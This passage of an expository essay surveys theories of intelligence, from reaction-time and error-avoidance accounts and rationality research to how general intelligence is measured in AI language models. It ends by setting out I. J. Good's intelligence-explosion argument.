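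The rule could also arise without any lapses. In the psychologist Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. Suppose a decision takes 100 units of evidence, and two people gather an average of 10 and 8 units per moment. When noise adds 4 units per moment for both, they take 7.1 and 8.3 moments. When it subtracts 4, they take 16.7 and 25. The same difference in speed therefore produces a gap of 1.2 moments when both are fast and 8.3 when both are slow. People also differ in things like how fast they can move a finger, which obscures a small gap much more than a large one.

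Slow responses could be the best guide to the mental speed that Jensen thought was behind *g*. High scorers would then have more of that speed, and their lack of slow responses would only be the easiest way to see it. But the worst performance rule could also result from the executive failures described in process overlap theory, or from errors in nerve signals that a damaged brain might make.

Dutilh and colleagues ran an unusually strict test of the diffusion explanation. They asked 916 people to judge whether a grid had more black or white dots, and measured their working memory instead of IQ. The analyst chose the methods while the memory scores were still shuffled, so he couldn't pick those that gave the result he wanted. When the researchers put the scores back in order, they found evidence against the worst performance rule. Schubert later pooled studies and found that the rule is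 likely real on average, but it clearly doesn't appear in every task.

Sorjonen and colleagues think the rule may be little more than a statistical effect. If people with lower intelligence have more variable reaction times, their slowest responses will differ most from other people's. That is true, but it doesn't explain why their times vary more. More tellingly, the rule reverses for income. When researchers ranked each person's earnings over several years, intelligence correlated most with the *best* years. Nerves and muscles limit how fast anyone can press a button, so people differ mainly in how far they fall short of that limit. Earnings have no such limit, so people can differ in how high they go.

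## Intelligence as the avoidance of error

According to the error account, all thinking has a best possible performance, as pressing a button does, and people differ in how far they fall short of it.

### What counts as an error

The account can be made exact in four steps:

1. Choose a set of tasks.
2. Choose a standard that fixes the correct response to each task.
3. Measure how far an agent (anything that makes choices) departs from the standard on each task, and add up the departures, giving more weight to serious ones.
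4. Call the agent with the smallest total the most intelligent.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. One possible standard is logic, which rules out beliefs that contradict each other. Another is probability theory, which rules out thinking that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A third is the best action, meaning the one with the best expected result. These standards can conflict. A man who is certain his lottery ticket will win, and who quits his job the day before the draw, may still satisfy logic and probability theory.

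With actions, an error can have a size. Suppose Rosa has to get to an interview. She thinks of the bus, which would get her there on time with a probability of 60%, and a taxi, which would do so with a probability of 80%. She takes the bus. She never thinks of the train, which would have given her a 95% chance. Her total shortfall is 35 points, and it has two parts:

95 − 60 = (95 − 80) + (80 − 60)

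She lost 20 points through a slip, because she had thought of the taxi but took the bus. She lost another 15 because she didn't think of the train, which was better than the taxi.

### Blank answers, little knowledge and missing ideas

If intelligence is only a low number of errors, the surest way to be intelligent is to attempt nothing. A stone has no false beliefs, and a pupil who hands in a blank sheet after a dictation has made no spelling mistakes.

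The obvious fix is to count blanks as errors. But on a test with 80 questions, the wrong answers and blanks add up to 80 minus the right answers, so this count ranks people exactly as the ordinary score does. Blanks could instead count for less than errors, but the choice of how much less can change who wins. Suppose Amir gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, while Beth gets 50 right and leaves 30 blank. Beth wins only if a blank counts for less than two-thirds of an error.

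| | Errors | Right answers | Right answers, minus ¼ per error | Right answers, minus 1 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 20 | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| Beth | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Until 2016, the SAT deducted a quarter point for each wrong answer so that blind guessing among five options would gain nothing on average. That is a good reason to penalize guessing, but it doesn't show whether Amir or Beth is more intelligent. Outside a test there is no list of 80 questions, so nobody can count what a person has left blank.

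Differences in knowledge also make it hard to decide what counts as an error. Ancient Greek astronomers had a good argument that the Earth stands still. If it moved round the sun, the stars should seem to shift against each other during the year, and nobody could see a shift. The shift is real but too small for the naked eye, and nobody measured it reliably until 1838. If we score people by the truth of their beliefs, these astronomers do worse than a modern child who has memorised that the Earth goes round the sun. Scoring people by how well they reason from what they know gives the astronomers a high score, but it also gives one to someone who knows almost nothing and correctly draws a few trivial conclusions from it.

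The view that intelligence is the avoidance of error is hardest to apply when people fail to have an idea. For decades, travellers carried heavy suitcases through stations and airports, although everyone knew about wheels. Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, patented a wheeled suitcase in 1972. It is unclear whether all the earlier travellers made an error by not thinking of one.

If travellers were making an error by carrying their suitcases before Sadow thought of adding wheels, then missing any good idea counts as an error, even if nobody has had the idea yet. People can avoid such errors only by inventing things, so "making few errors" becomes another name for a positive ability to come up with ideas. If those travellers weren't making an error, the account leaves out discovery, because Sadow's idea doesn't count towards his intelligence and he ranks level with anyone else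 who carried a suitcase without mishap.

A defender might count a missed idea as an error only when the person could have reached it from what they knew. But more inventive people could then make more errors, because they can reach more ideas. Overlooking a clever checkmate would be an error for a chess grandmaster but not for a beginner. A beginner who never missed anything within a beginner's reach would therefore score as well as a flawless grandmaster.

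A good argument for the error account is that avoiding slips can produce impressive results. Someone who gets 5% of steps wrong will complete a ten-step calculation correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who gets 1% wrong. Over a hundred steps, the figures are 0.6% and 37%. A small difference in carefulness can look like a large difference in ability. But these figures apply only if both people know which steps to take.

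### What people call stupid

Everyday use of the word "stupid" is closer to the error account than IQ is. Aczel, Palfi and Kekecs (2015), in *What is stupid?*, collected stories from websites and from students' daily reports in which someone had called an action stupid. They gave 154 Hungarian students a selection of these stories, including some with altered details, and asked them how stupid each action was and what had caused it. The students agreed closely on which actions were stupid (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The stories formed three groups:

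| Kind of action | Share of stories | Average stupidity out of 10 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident ignorance | 49% | 8.5 | Burglars who wanted phones stole satellite navigation devices, and the police tracked them |
| Lack of control | 18% | 8.0 | Someone cancelled on a good friend to go on playing video games |
| Absent-mindedness or impracticality | 33% | 7.3 | Someone put too much air in their car tyres |

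The psychologist Jonathan Baron had made a related point in 1985. People who call a political leader stupid usually mean that the leader was irrational, not that a larger working memory would have prevented the mistake.

But the students weren't applying a standard of correct thought either. When Aczel and colleagues rewrote some stories to make the consequences more serious, the odds that a student would call the action stupid roughly tripled. A driver can therefore seem more stupid than another who made the same mistake, just because of bad luck. People can also be wrong about what is rational. Many have insisted that the correct solution to the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a game show, is wrong.

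Aczel and colleagues point out that nobody hears about people who lack the knowledge for a risky action and don't try it. Similarly, nobody would report a traveller as stupid for failing to invent the wheeled suitcase. The everyday idea of stupidity therefore favours people who attempt nothing, which is also a weakness of the error account.

### Rationality and IQ

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, agrees with Baron that intelligence and rationality are different. Much of his evidence comes from cognitive biases, errors that people tend to make in the same direction. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

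In Stanovich's theory, an "autonomous mind" supplies the quick answer. An "algorithmic mind" can suppress it and work out a better one, but a "reflective mind" has to notice that this is worth doing. He thinks IQ tests measure only the algorithmic mind. Someone taking an IQ test already knows to think hard, while someone signing a loan agreement may not.

Intelligence correlates at only about 0.20 to 0.35 with performance on many tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning, according to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*. Some biases are practically independent of intelligence when each person sees just one version of a problem. For example, one group might read that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients, and another that 400 of the 600 will die. People tend to like the treatment better in the first version, and more intelligent people are nearly as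 likely to do so as anyone else. Someone who saw both versions could notice that they match, but people usually see only one in everyday life.

Other results suggest a closer link. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 adults aged 18 to 35 and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between a rationality factor and a general factor of intelligence. This estimate is higher than 0.20 to 0.35 partly because their method removes measurement error. A correlation of 0.54 still leaves about 70% of the differences in rationality unexplained. The ability to control attention explained part of the link between rationality and fluid reasoning, which fits process overlap theory.

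Burgoyne and colleagues also mention that scores on Stanovich's own 20-part test of rationality correlated at 0.695 with a short test of vocabulary and analogies. Raven's Progressive Matrices had a similar loading on *g*, 0.67, in the work of Johnson and colleagues. If a correlation of that size makes Raven's a good measure of intelligence, it is hard to say that the rationality test measures something IQ tests miss. It could still measure something extra, just as Raven's does. *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a summary on a testing company's forum, describes a twin study by Timothy Bates that also places rationality under general ability.

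Research on gambling choices gives the error account more direct support. Economists had wondered whether intelligent people like risk more than others do. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis, links higher ability to fewer mistakes, not to a greater liking for risk. Mistakes can look like risk preferences. Suppose a woman faces ten choices and prefers the safe option in three of them. If she picks the opposite of what she wants one time in five, she will choose the safe option 3.8 times on average, so she will look more cautious than she is.

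### Whether biases share a factor

If intelligence were the avoidance of error in general, people who avoid one bias should tend to avoid the others. Burgoyne and colleagues used four tasks to check this:

- In the conjunction task, people had to avoid judging a feminist bank teller more likely than a bank teller.
- In the stereotype task, they read that a sample contained 996 women and 4 men, and then read a description of a randomly chosen member that sounded like a man. The researchers counted "woman" as correct.
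- In the card task, they saw four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, and chose two to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A has an even number on the other side. Most people pick the A and the 4. The correct choice is the A and the 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.
- In the diagnosis task, they estimated probabilities such as a patient's chance of having skin cancer after a positive test, when 1% of people have it and the test is right 99.5% of the time. The answer is about 67%.

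The researchers give the average correlation between the four tasks as 0.24, but people who did better on the other three tasks were further from the right answers on the diagnosis task. Scoring all four tasks so that a higher number means fewer errors lowers the average correlation to about 0.09.

The researchers scored the diagnosis task by the size of each error, which may have contributed to this, because it can give a better score to someone who understood less. Someone who understands the test's accuracy but forgets that the disease is rare will answer 99.5% and be wrong by more than 32 points, while someone who understands nothing and answers 50% will be wrong by only 17.

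Burgoyne and colleagues left that task out of their rationality factor. The remaining loadings were 0.86 for the conjunction task, 0.57 for the stereotype task and 0.33 for the card task. The three tasks still had something in common after the researchers removed the effect of general intelligence. But two of them involve resisting a stereotype in a probability problem, so what they share may be much narrower than rationality.

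Croatian researchers used more tasks and found an even weaker pattern. Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, concluded in 2022 that the tasks have "very little in common". Erceg (2023), in *Decision-making skills and styles as predictors of managerial performance*, reports that a single factor accounted for 12% of the variance across ten tasks in a sample of 253 people, and 22% across seven tasks in a sample of 210. In ordinary mental test batteries, the general factor accounts for about 40%. Skill with numbers and actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to look for reasons why one might be wrong, together explained 61% of this small rationality factor in one sample and 75% in the other.

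Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, likewise rejected a single factor, because most of the reliable differences between people on each of their seven tasks were unique to that task. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, found that two factors fitted their ten decision tasks better than one. They interpreted one factor as gaps in people's knowledge of how to reason, and the other as harmful rules or beliefs they had picked up. This resembles the distinction between missing ideas and positive mistakes.

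Poor measurement explains some of these weak correlations. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent scores, the tasks that Burgoyne and colleagues used had reliabilities of 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for their reasoning tests. Correcting for this with Spearman's formula would raise the correlations among the three tasks that agreed from 0.19–0.49 to about 0.34–0.87. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of 41 biases and found that some biases still lacked a reliable measure. Until they have one, the evidence can't rule out a somewhat stronger shared factor.

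Still, the sum of a person's biases depends heavily on which biases are on the list. Errors on IQ tests do share a factor, but it is only the general factor with its sign reversed. The special errors that Stanovich studies have only a little in common beyond that.

It is also unclear whether people avoid these errors by catching themselves. Erceg found that the test containing the bat-and-ball problem was statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary numerical test that had no tempting wrong answers. Many people who solved such problems did so by intuition, with no wrong answer to suppress, and they tended to be the most able.

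Caution helps as well. Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, gave 250 people seven bias tasks. The people who did best reasoned well, were less confident in their answers, and needed to be surer before committing to a decision. This caution is useful when a puzzle is designed to mislead, but in someone looking for a new idea it might prevent some discoveries as well as errors.

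### Worse than chance

David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks stupidity is more than a lack of intelligence. In a 2016 podcast conversation with Sam Harris, he illustrated this with a Rubik's cube. Someone who turns the faces at random is merely ignorant and could eventually solve the cube by luck, though it has about 43 quintillion arrangements. An intelligent person uses a method that solves it in a modest number of moves. A stupid person keeps turning the same face, which can produce only four arrangements, and will never solve it.

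Krakauer's distinction would survive swapping the labels on a scale of right and wrong answers, because chance is a fixed point on that scale. People can score below chance only if they are following a rule that leads them to wrong answers. The adults whom Burgoyne and colleagues tested scored below chance on three tasks. They solved an average of 2.3 out of 7 conjunction problems, when tossing a coin would have given 3.5. On the stereotype task they were right 37% of the time, against 50% for a coin. They solved an average of 0.7 out of 10 card problems, when choosing two of the four cards at random would have solved 1.7.

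The same people solved nearly half of 18 difficult pattern puzzles from Raven's Matrices, when guessing among the eight options would have got them about two right. In Krakauer's terms, they were stupid about some problems and intelligent about others, so his distinction applies better to the rules people use than to people.

The researchers chose problems with tempting wrong answers, so low scores were to be expected. Some of the answers they counted as errors are also debatable. In a group of 996 women and 4 men, the odds that a person picked at random is a woman are 249 to 1. A description that fitted men 300 times as often as women would outweigh those odds and make "man" the better answer. Someone who answers "man" may be making an error, or may think the description is stronger evidence than the researchers do.

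### Go before and after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers a rare chance to tell players' slips from ideas they lack. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one, and stronger programs followed.

A program that plays better than any human can serve as a standard for scoring human moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) explains that a program only as good as professionals wouldn't be enough, because if the professionals became better than the program, its scores couldn't show the improvement.

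In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues scored more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move gives a 52% chance and the human's gives 49%, the shortfall is three percentage points, and a smaller shortfall means higher decision quality. Like Rosa's 35 points, this score doesn't separate slips from missing ideas.

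The researchers therefore also measured novelty. They compared each game with previous ones to find the first move that hadn't been played before in that sequence. The earlier that move came, the more novel the game was.

Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played novel moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions. Scientific American reports that, on average, novel moves contributed more to the improvement than familiar ones.

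The results suggest that professionals had been losing points partly because they lacked ideas. If slips had been the only cause, they could have improved by playing the known good moves more reliably, without any increase in novelty. For generations, for instance, teachers had discouraged players from invading a corner at the 3-3 point very early in the game. Professionals took up the move after programs played it repeatedly. Anyone who counted errors in 2015 by the best human standard would have missed many that programs can now detect, because the experts who set the standard lacked the same ideas.

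The timing doesn't prove that programs caused the improvement, since there was no comparable group of professionals without access to them. A move also counted as novel if it was new to the recorded human games, so a player could score highly for novelty by copying a program. Shin and colleagues concluded that memorised sequences couldn't explain all the improvement and were unlikely to explain the rise in novelty. The 2020 work also suggests that players' decisions improved when they could observe a program's reasoning. But learning a good idea from a program is easier than having it first, and the study can't show how many of the new moves people invented.

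The standard also has a weakness. Players who train with programs will come to choose the same moves as a program, even where those moves are mistakes. Strong Go programs do have blind spots. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat one of the best, KataGo, in 14 of 15 games, using a strategy that another program had discovered. He slowly encircled a large group of its stones while drawing its replies elsewhere on the board, and KataGo did not defend the group even when it was almost surrounded.

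## Measuring general intelligence in machines

KataGo plays Go better than any human and can do nothing else. To compare the general intelligence of machines with each other or with people, researchers need a measure that covers many tasks. IQ is unsuitable because it only ranks people against others of the same age. Researchers have tried two approaches. One is to define intelligence in a way that applies to anything that acts or learns. The other is to give AI models a battery of tests and see whether a general factor appears.

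### Reward in every environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the broadest definition. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing one wins 32% of rounds and guessing two wins 64%, so an agent that notices the bias can double its winnings.

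The agent's score is a weighted sum of its results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

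There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

Three invented environments show what the weights do (real chess would need far more than 10 bits):

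| | Bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Biased coins | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores about 0.001 and the generalist about 0.078, roughly 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a trivial program that only keeps count of which actions have brought rewards.

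Unlike an IQ, this score doesn't depend on how anyone else performs. It has a true zero, which is no expected reward in any environment, and a maximum, which is the score of Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Any other agent's intelligence could be stated as its shortfall from AIXI, much like Rosa's shortfall from catching the train. This gives the error account an exact standard, though nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute *K* for every environment.

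Legg and Hutter judge intelligence by average success, so luck doesn't count. They imagine a questioner who gives a player $10 for each yes, but shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no in that round and survive, but yes was still the more intelligent choice given what the players knew.

The weights are the weak point, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a short command for chess, chess might take 3 bits and the other two environments 10 and 12. The specialist would then score 0.125 and the generalist 0.0006. Legg and Hutter answer that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable language. But ten bits are enough to change a weight by a factor of 1,024. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*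 (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial" and cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter that a perverse choice can bring AIXI's score close to the minimum. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if it uses the same language as the measure.

According to *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), the simplest problems get very high weight even with a sensible language. An environment that takes 300 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so being brilliant at it would add practically nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score, but they suspect that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

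### Learning from little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. As Krakauer sums up the objection, developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data, even if it has no general ability to reason. If one person plays a card game well after three hands and another needs three thousand, they may end up equally skilled, but most people would call the first more intelligent.

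Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, a system's score on a task is

difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The numerator is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. The denominator is how much relevant information the system started with or picked up in training. A system that needs ten times as much information to reach the same skill scores a tenth as high. Averaging over tasks gives a single number, but someone has to choose the tasks and how much weight each gets. Chollet chose tasks that matter to humans, because he thinks general intelligence only makes sense relative to some range of tasks.

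Chollet's full formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on program lengths that nobody can compute, so he also made a practical test called ARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved. It measures efficiency only indirectly, by using puzzles that are supposed to be new to the solver.

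### A profile with a total

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on unfamiliar problems, working memory, long-term memory, vision and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

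The profile of ten scores is more informative than the total score. A system with full marks on five abilities and none on the other five gets 50%, and so does a system half as good as an educated adult at everything. The ten abilities also count equally toward the total, whether or not they are equally important. Because each ability can add at most 10%, a machine far better than any mathematician would score no higher in mathematics than one that matched the adult standard.

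All three definitions can therefore give a single number, but only after someone has chosen weights. Psychologists who extract a general factor derive the weights from the correlations between test scores. In 2024, Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai proposed that researchers use "artificial general intelligence" to mean positive correlations across AI systems' test scores, rather than a particular level of performance. In that sense, a collection of AI systems could have general intelligence even if they all performed poorly.

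### Do AI models have a general factor?

Researchers look for a general factor among machines by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, as the tests. Nearly all this work is on large language models, which are programs trained to predict text.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reported the first large result. The researchers started with 3,862 models listed on the Hugging Face website in March 2024. Many were near-copies, so they removed models with very similar scores or names, leaving 591. On 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the differences in scores, well above the usual 40% or so.

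This doesn't mean that models are more general than people. Ilić and Gignac point out that several of their tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, so random error did little to weaken the correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. None of the tests was spatial, and a narrower battery produces a stronger general factor. Some tests were almost duplicates. Scores in European and American history correlated at 0.97, and three of the mathematics scores drew on the same elementary mathematics test. The researchers also dropped questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test, as makers of human tests do.

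The researchers had expected four group factors under a general factor, but that statistical model failed, so they settled on a general factor with one group factor for reading and knowledge. They avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because the scores might reflect what the AI models had learned in training rather than an ability to solve new problems.

A more recent analysis gives a similar result. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

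Krakauer asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though only 42% of the possible scores were available. Among the eight benchmarks with enough models in common, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single component explained 90% of the variance in these models' scores.

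That figure isn't directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 66%. Krakauer used principal components, which also count some of what is specific to each test. By his method, twelve tests with an average correlation of 0.73 would give about 75%.

He then removed the effect of release date. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. A model that scores 66% when the line predicts 60% for its release date gets +6. The correlations among these differences were still all positive, and the first component explained 77% of their variance.

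Finally, he split the models by period and analysed four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that models improved at everything together in 2023 because every laboratory was training bigger networks on more text. The laboratories later diverged, as some trained models to reason at length before answering or to use tools such as code interpreters.

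The last row is weak evidence for this. With only four models and four benchmarks, random scores would typically give the first component around 60%, and Krakauer treats that period as descriptive. The drop from 92% to 80% is better evidence, though it compares only eight models with seven. Adding the science benchmark gives a similar drop, from 92% to 77%. A test for a turning point in early 2024 was statistically significant, but Krakauer warns that it compared overlapping groups of models. He found no reliable second factor in any of the seven datasets large enough to test.

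Krakauer also reports trade-offs beneath the general component. Once he removed it, models that were relatively good at school arithmetic tended to be relatively bad at graduate-level science (−0.80), and the average correlation among the five benchmarks was −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but most of the effect comes from the subtraction itself. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the component, so each model's five leftovers must add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below it on others, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern of the leftovers is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which looks like the beginnings of two group factors.

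### Size, data and date

Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Release date could have the same effect among AI models. In Krakauer's data, it accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of the five core benchmarks. If it accounted for 60% on all five, and models' scores were otherwise unrelated, every correlation would be 0.60 and the first component would explain 68% of the variance. Yet knowing that a model was good at one thing *for its time* wouldn't help you predict how good it was for its time at another. The 77% that the first component still explained after Krakauer removed the trend is therefore more impressive than the original 90%.

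Model size is another candidate. Size here means the number of parameters, the values in a model's network that training adjusts. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor across 577 models. Scores rose sharply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. The correlation means that size accounts for about 29% of the variance in the general factor, and the rest comes from other sources.

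Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes the stronger claim that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. (Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.) He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from one benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, accounting for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. His own statistical model, which included size, instead gave two large factors, accounting for 41% and 36%.

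Kearns's other results undercut this. When he removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about what psychologists find in people. His model also differs from the ordinary one in rescaling the scores as well as including size. When he rescaled the scores without including size, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%. So the dominant factor disappeared because he rescaled the scores, and including size had little effect. His model predicted scores on held-back tasks somewhat better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

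Shared training data is harder to remove. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and many of the models on Hugging Face are adapted from a few originals. Testing them is like testing hundreds of people from a few dozen families who all went to the same school. If an original model is good at both history and arithmetic, its descendants probably will be too, and each one adds to the correlation. Some models may also have seen the test questions during training, and laboratories work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. Krakauer notes that nothing like this happens in ordinary testing of people.

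The general factor in models could therefore have quite different causes from human *g*, even if the two looked the same in a table of correlations. But researchers have much more control over models than over people. Borsboom and colleagues objected that nobody knows how to change Einstein's intelligence while leaving everything else about him alone. Engineers can come much closer to doing this with a language model. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment in which Google researchers built the language model PaLM 2 in four sizes, from 3.9 to 16.1 billion parameters, and gave each version 27 tests. Performance rose with size, though not equally on every test.

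This is better evidence of a common cause than any correlation between people's test scores, but it doesn't show that the cause is a single ability. A bigger network could have more of something like Spearman's mental energy, or it could just have room for more of Thomson's small separate elements, and so use more of them on every test.

### One index for all models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index works much like Rasch's model, with AI models in place of people and whole benchmarks in place of single questions. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. Such links are necessary because old benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right.

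*AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of about 126 and GPT-5 a score of 150 on Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. These scores look like IQs, but they don't rank models against a population. The scale also has no true zero, like Celsius, so GPT-6 Astra's 11% higher score doesn't mean it is 11% more capable than GPT-5. The index is based on the assumption that a single line of capability describes every model well enough. The large general factors support that assumption for comparing models with each other, but not with people, because a model's strengths and weaknesses may be arranged quite differently from a person's.

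### Uneven abilities

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten models from 2025, with versions in text and in pictures, and gave some of the same tests to small groups of people. In a text version of Raven's Matrices, nine people got 43% of the multiple-choice items right, and GPT-5 got 54%. People usually do much better with pictures (an earlier group scored 81% on picture puzzles of this type), whereas the models tended to do worse.

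In the second test, participants searched a set of boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. People's main difficulty was remembering where they had looked, and when the researchers showed them a record of their moves, they scored 0.98 out of 1. The models always had such a record, but GPT-5 scored only 0.63 in one picture version. It scored 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words that contained no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, averaged 0.41 on an easy picture version, and its results varied widely over three identical runs. Models did best on the third test, in which they had to work out a changing rule for sorting cards, and several reached the human range.

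The picture puzzles are also an exception to the positive correlations. Across the ten models, the total score on all three tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, but scores on the picture version of Raven's correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, this could be a fluke. If it holds up, one factor fits AI models' scores so well partly because most benchmarks consist of text.

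Models have improved a great deal since then, but unevenly. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of 43 research-level problems that almost no one could solve. The same month the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions and that humans can all solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, up from 0.5% for the best model in March. In a study of open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

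Even the 62.7% depends on what counts as part of the model. GPT-6 Astra got that score with the standard software the foundation uses to connect every model to the games. It scored 99.9% with different software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation considers the lower figure the fair one for comparing models. It is less clear which figure to use for comparisons with people, since few people would do their best work if they couldn't take notes. Krakauer likewise objects to benchmarks that forbid tools, which he likens to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write.

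## What each conception implies about machines exceeding human intelligence

The best-known argument that machines will leave human intelligence behind is sixty years old. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had been a colleague of Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
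2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each new machine could do the same, so there would be an "intelligence explosion".

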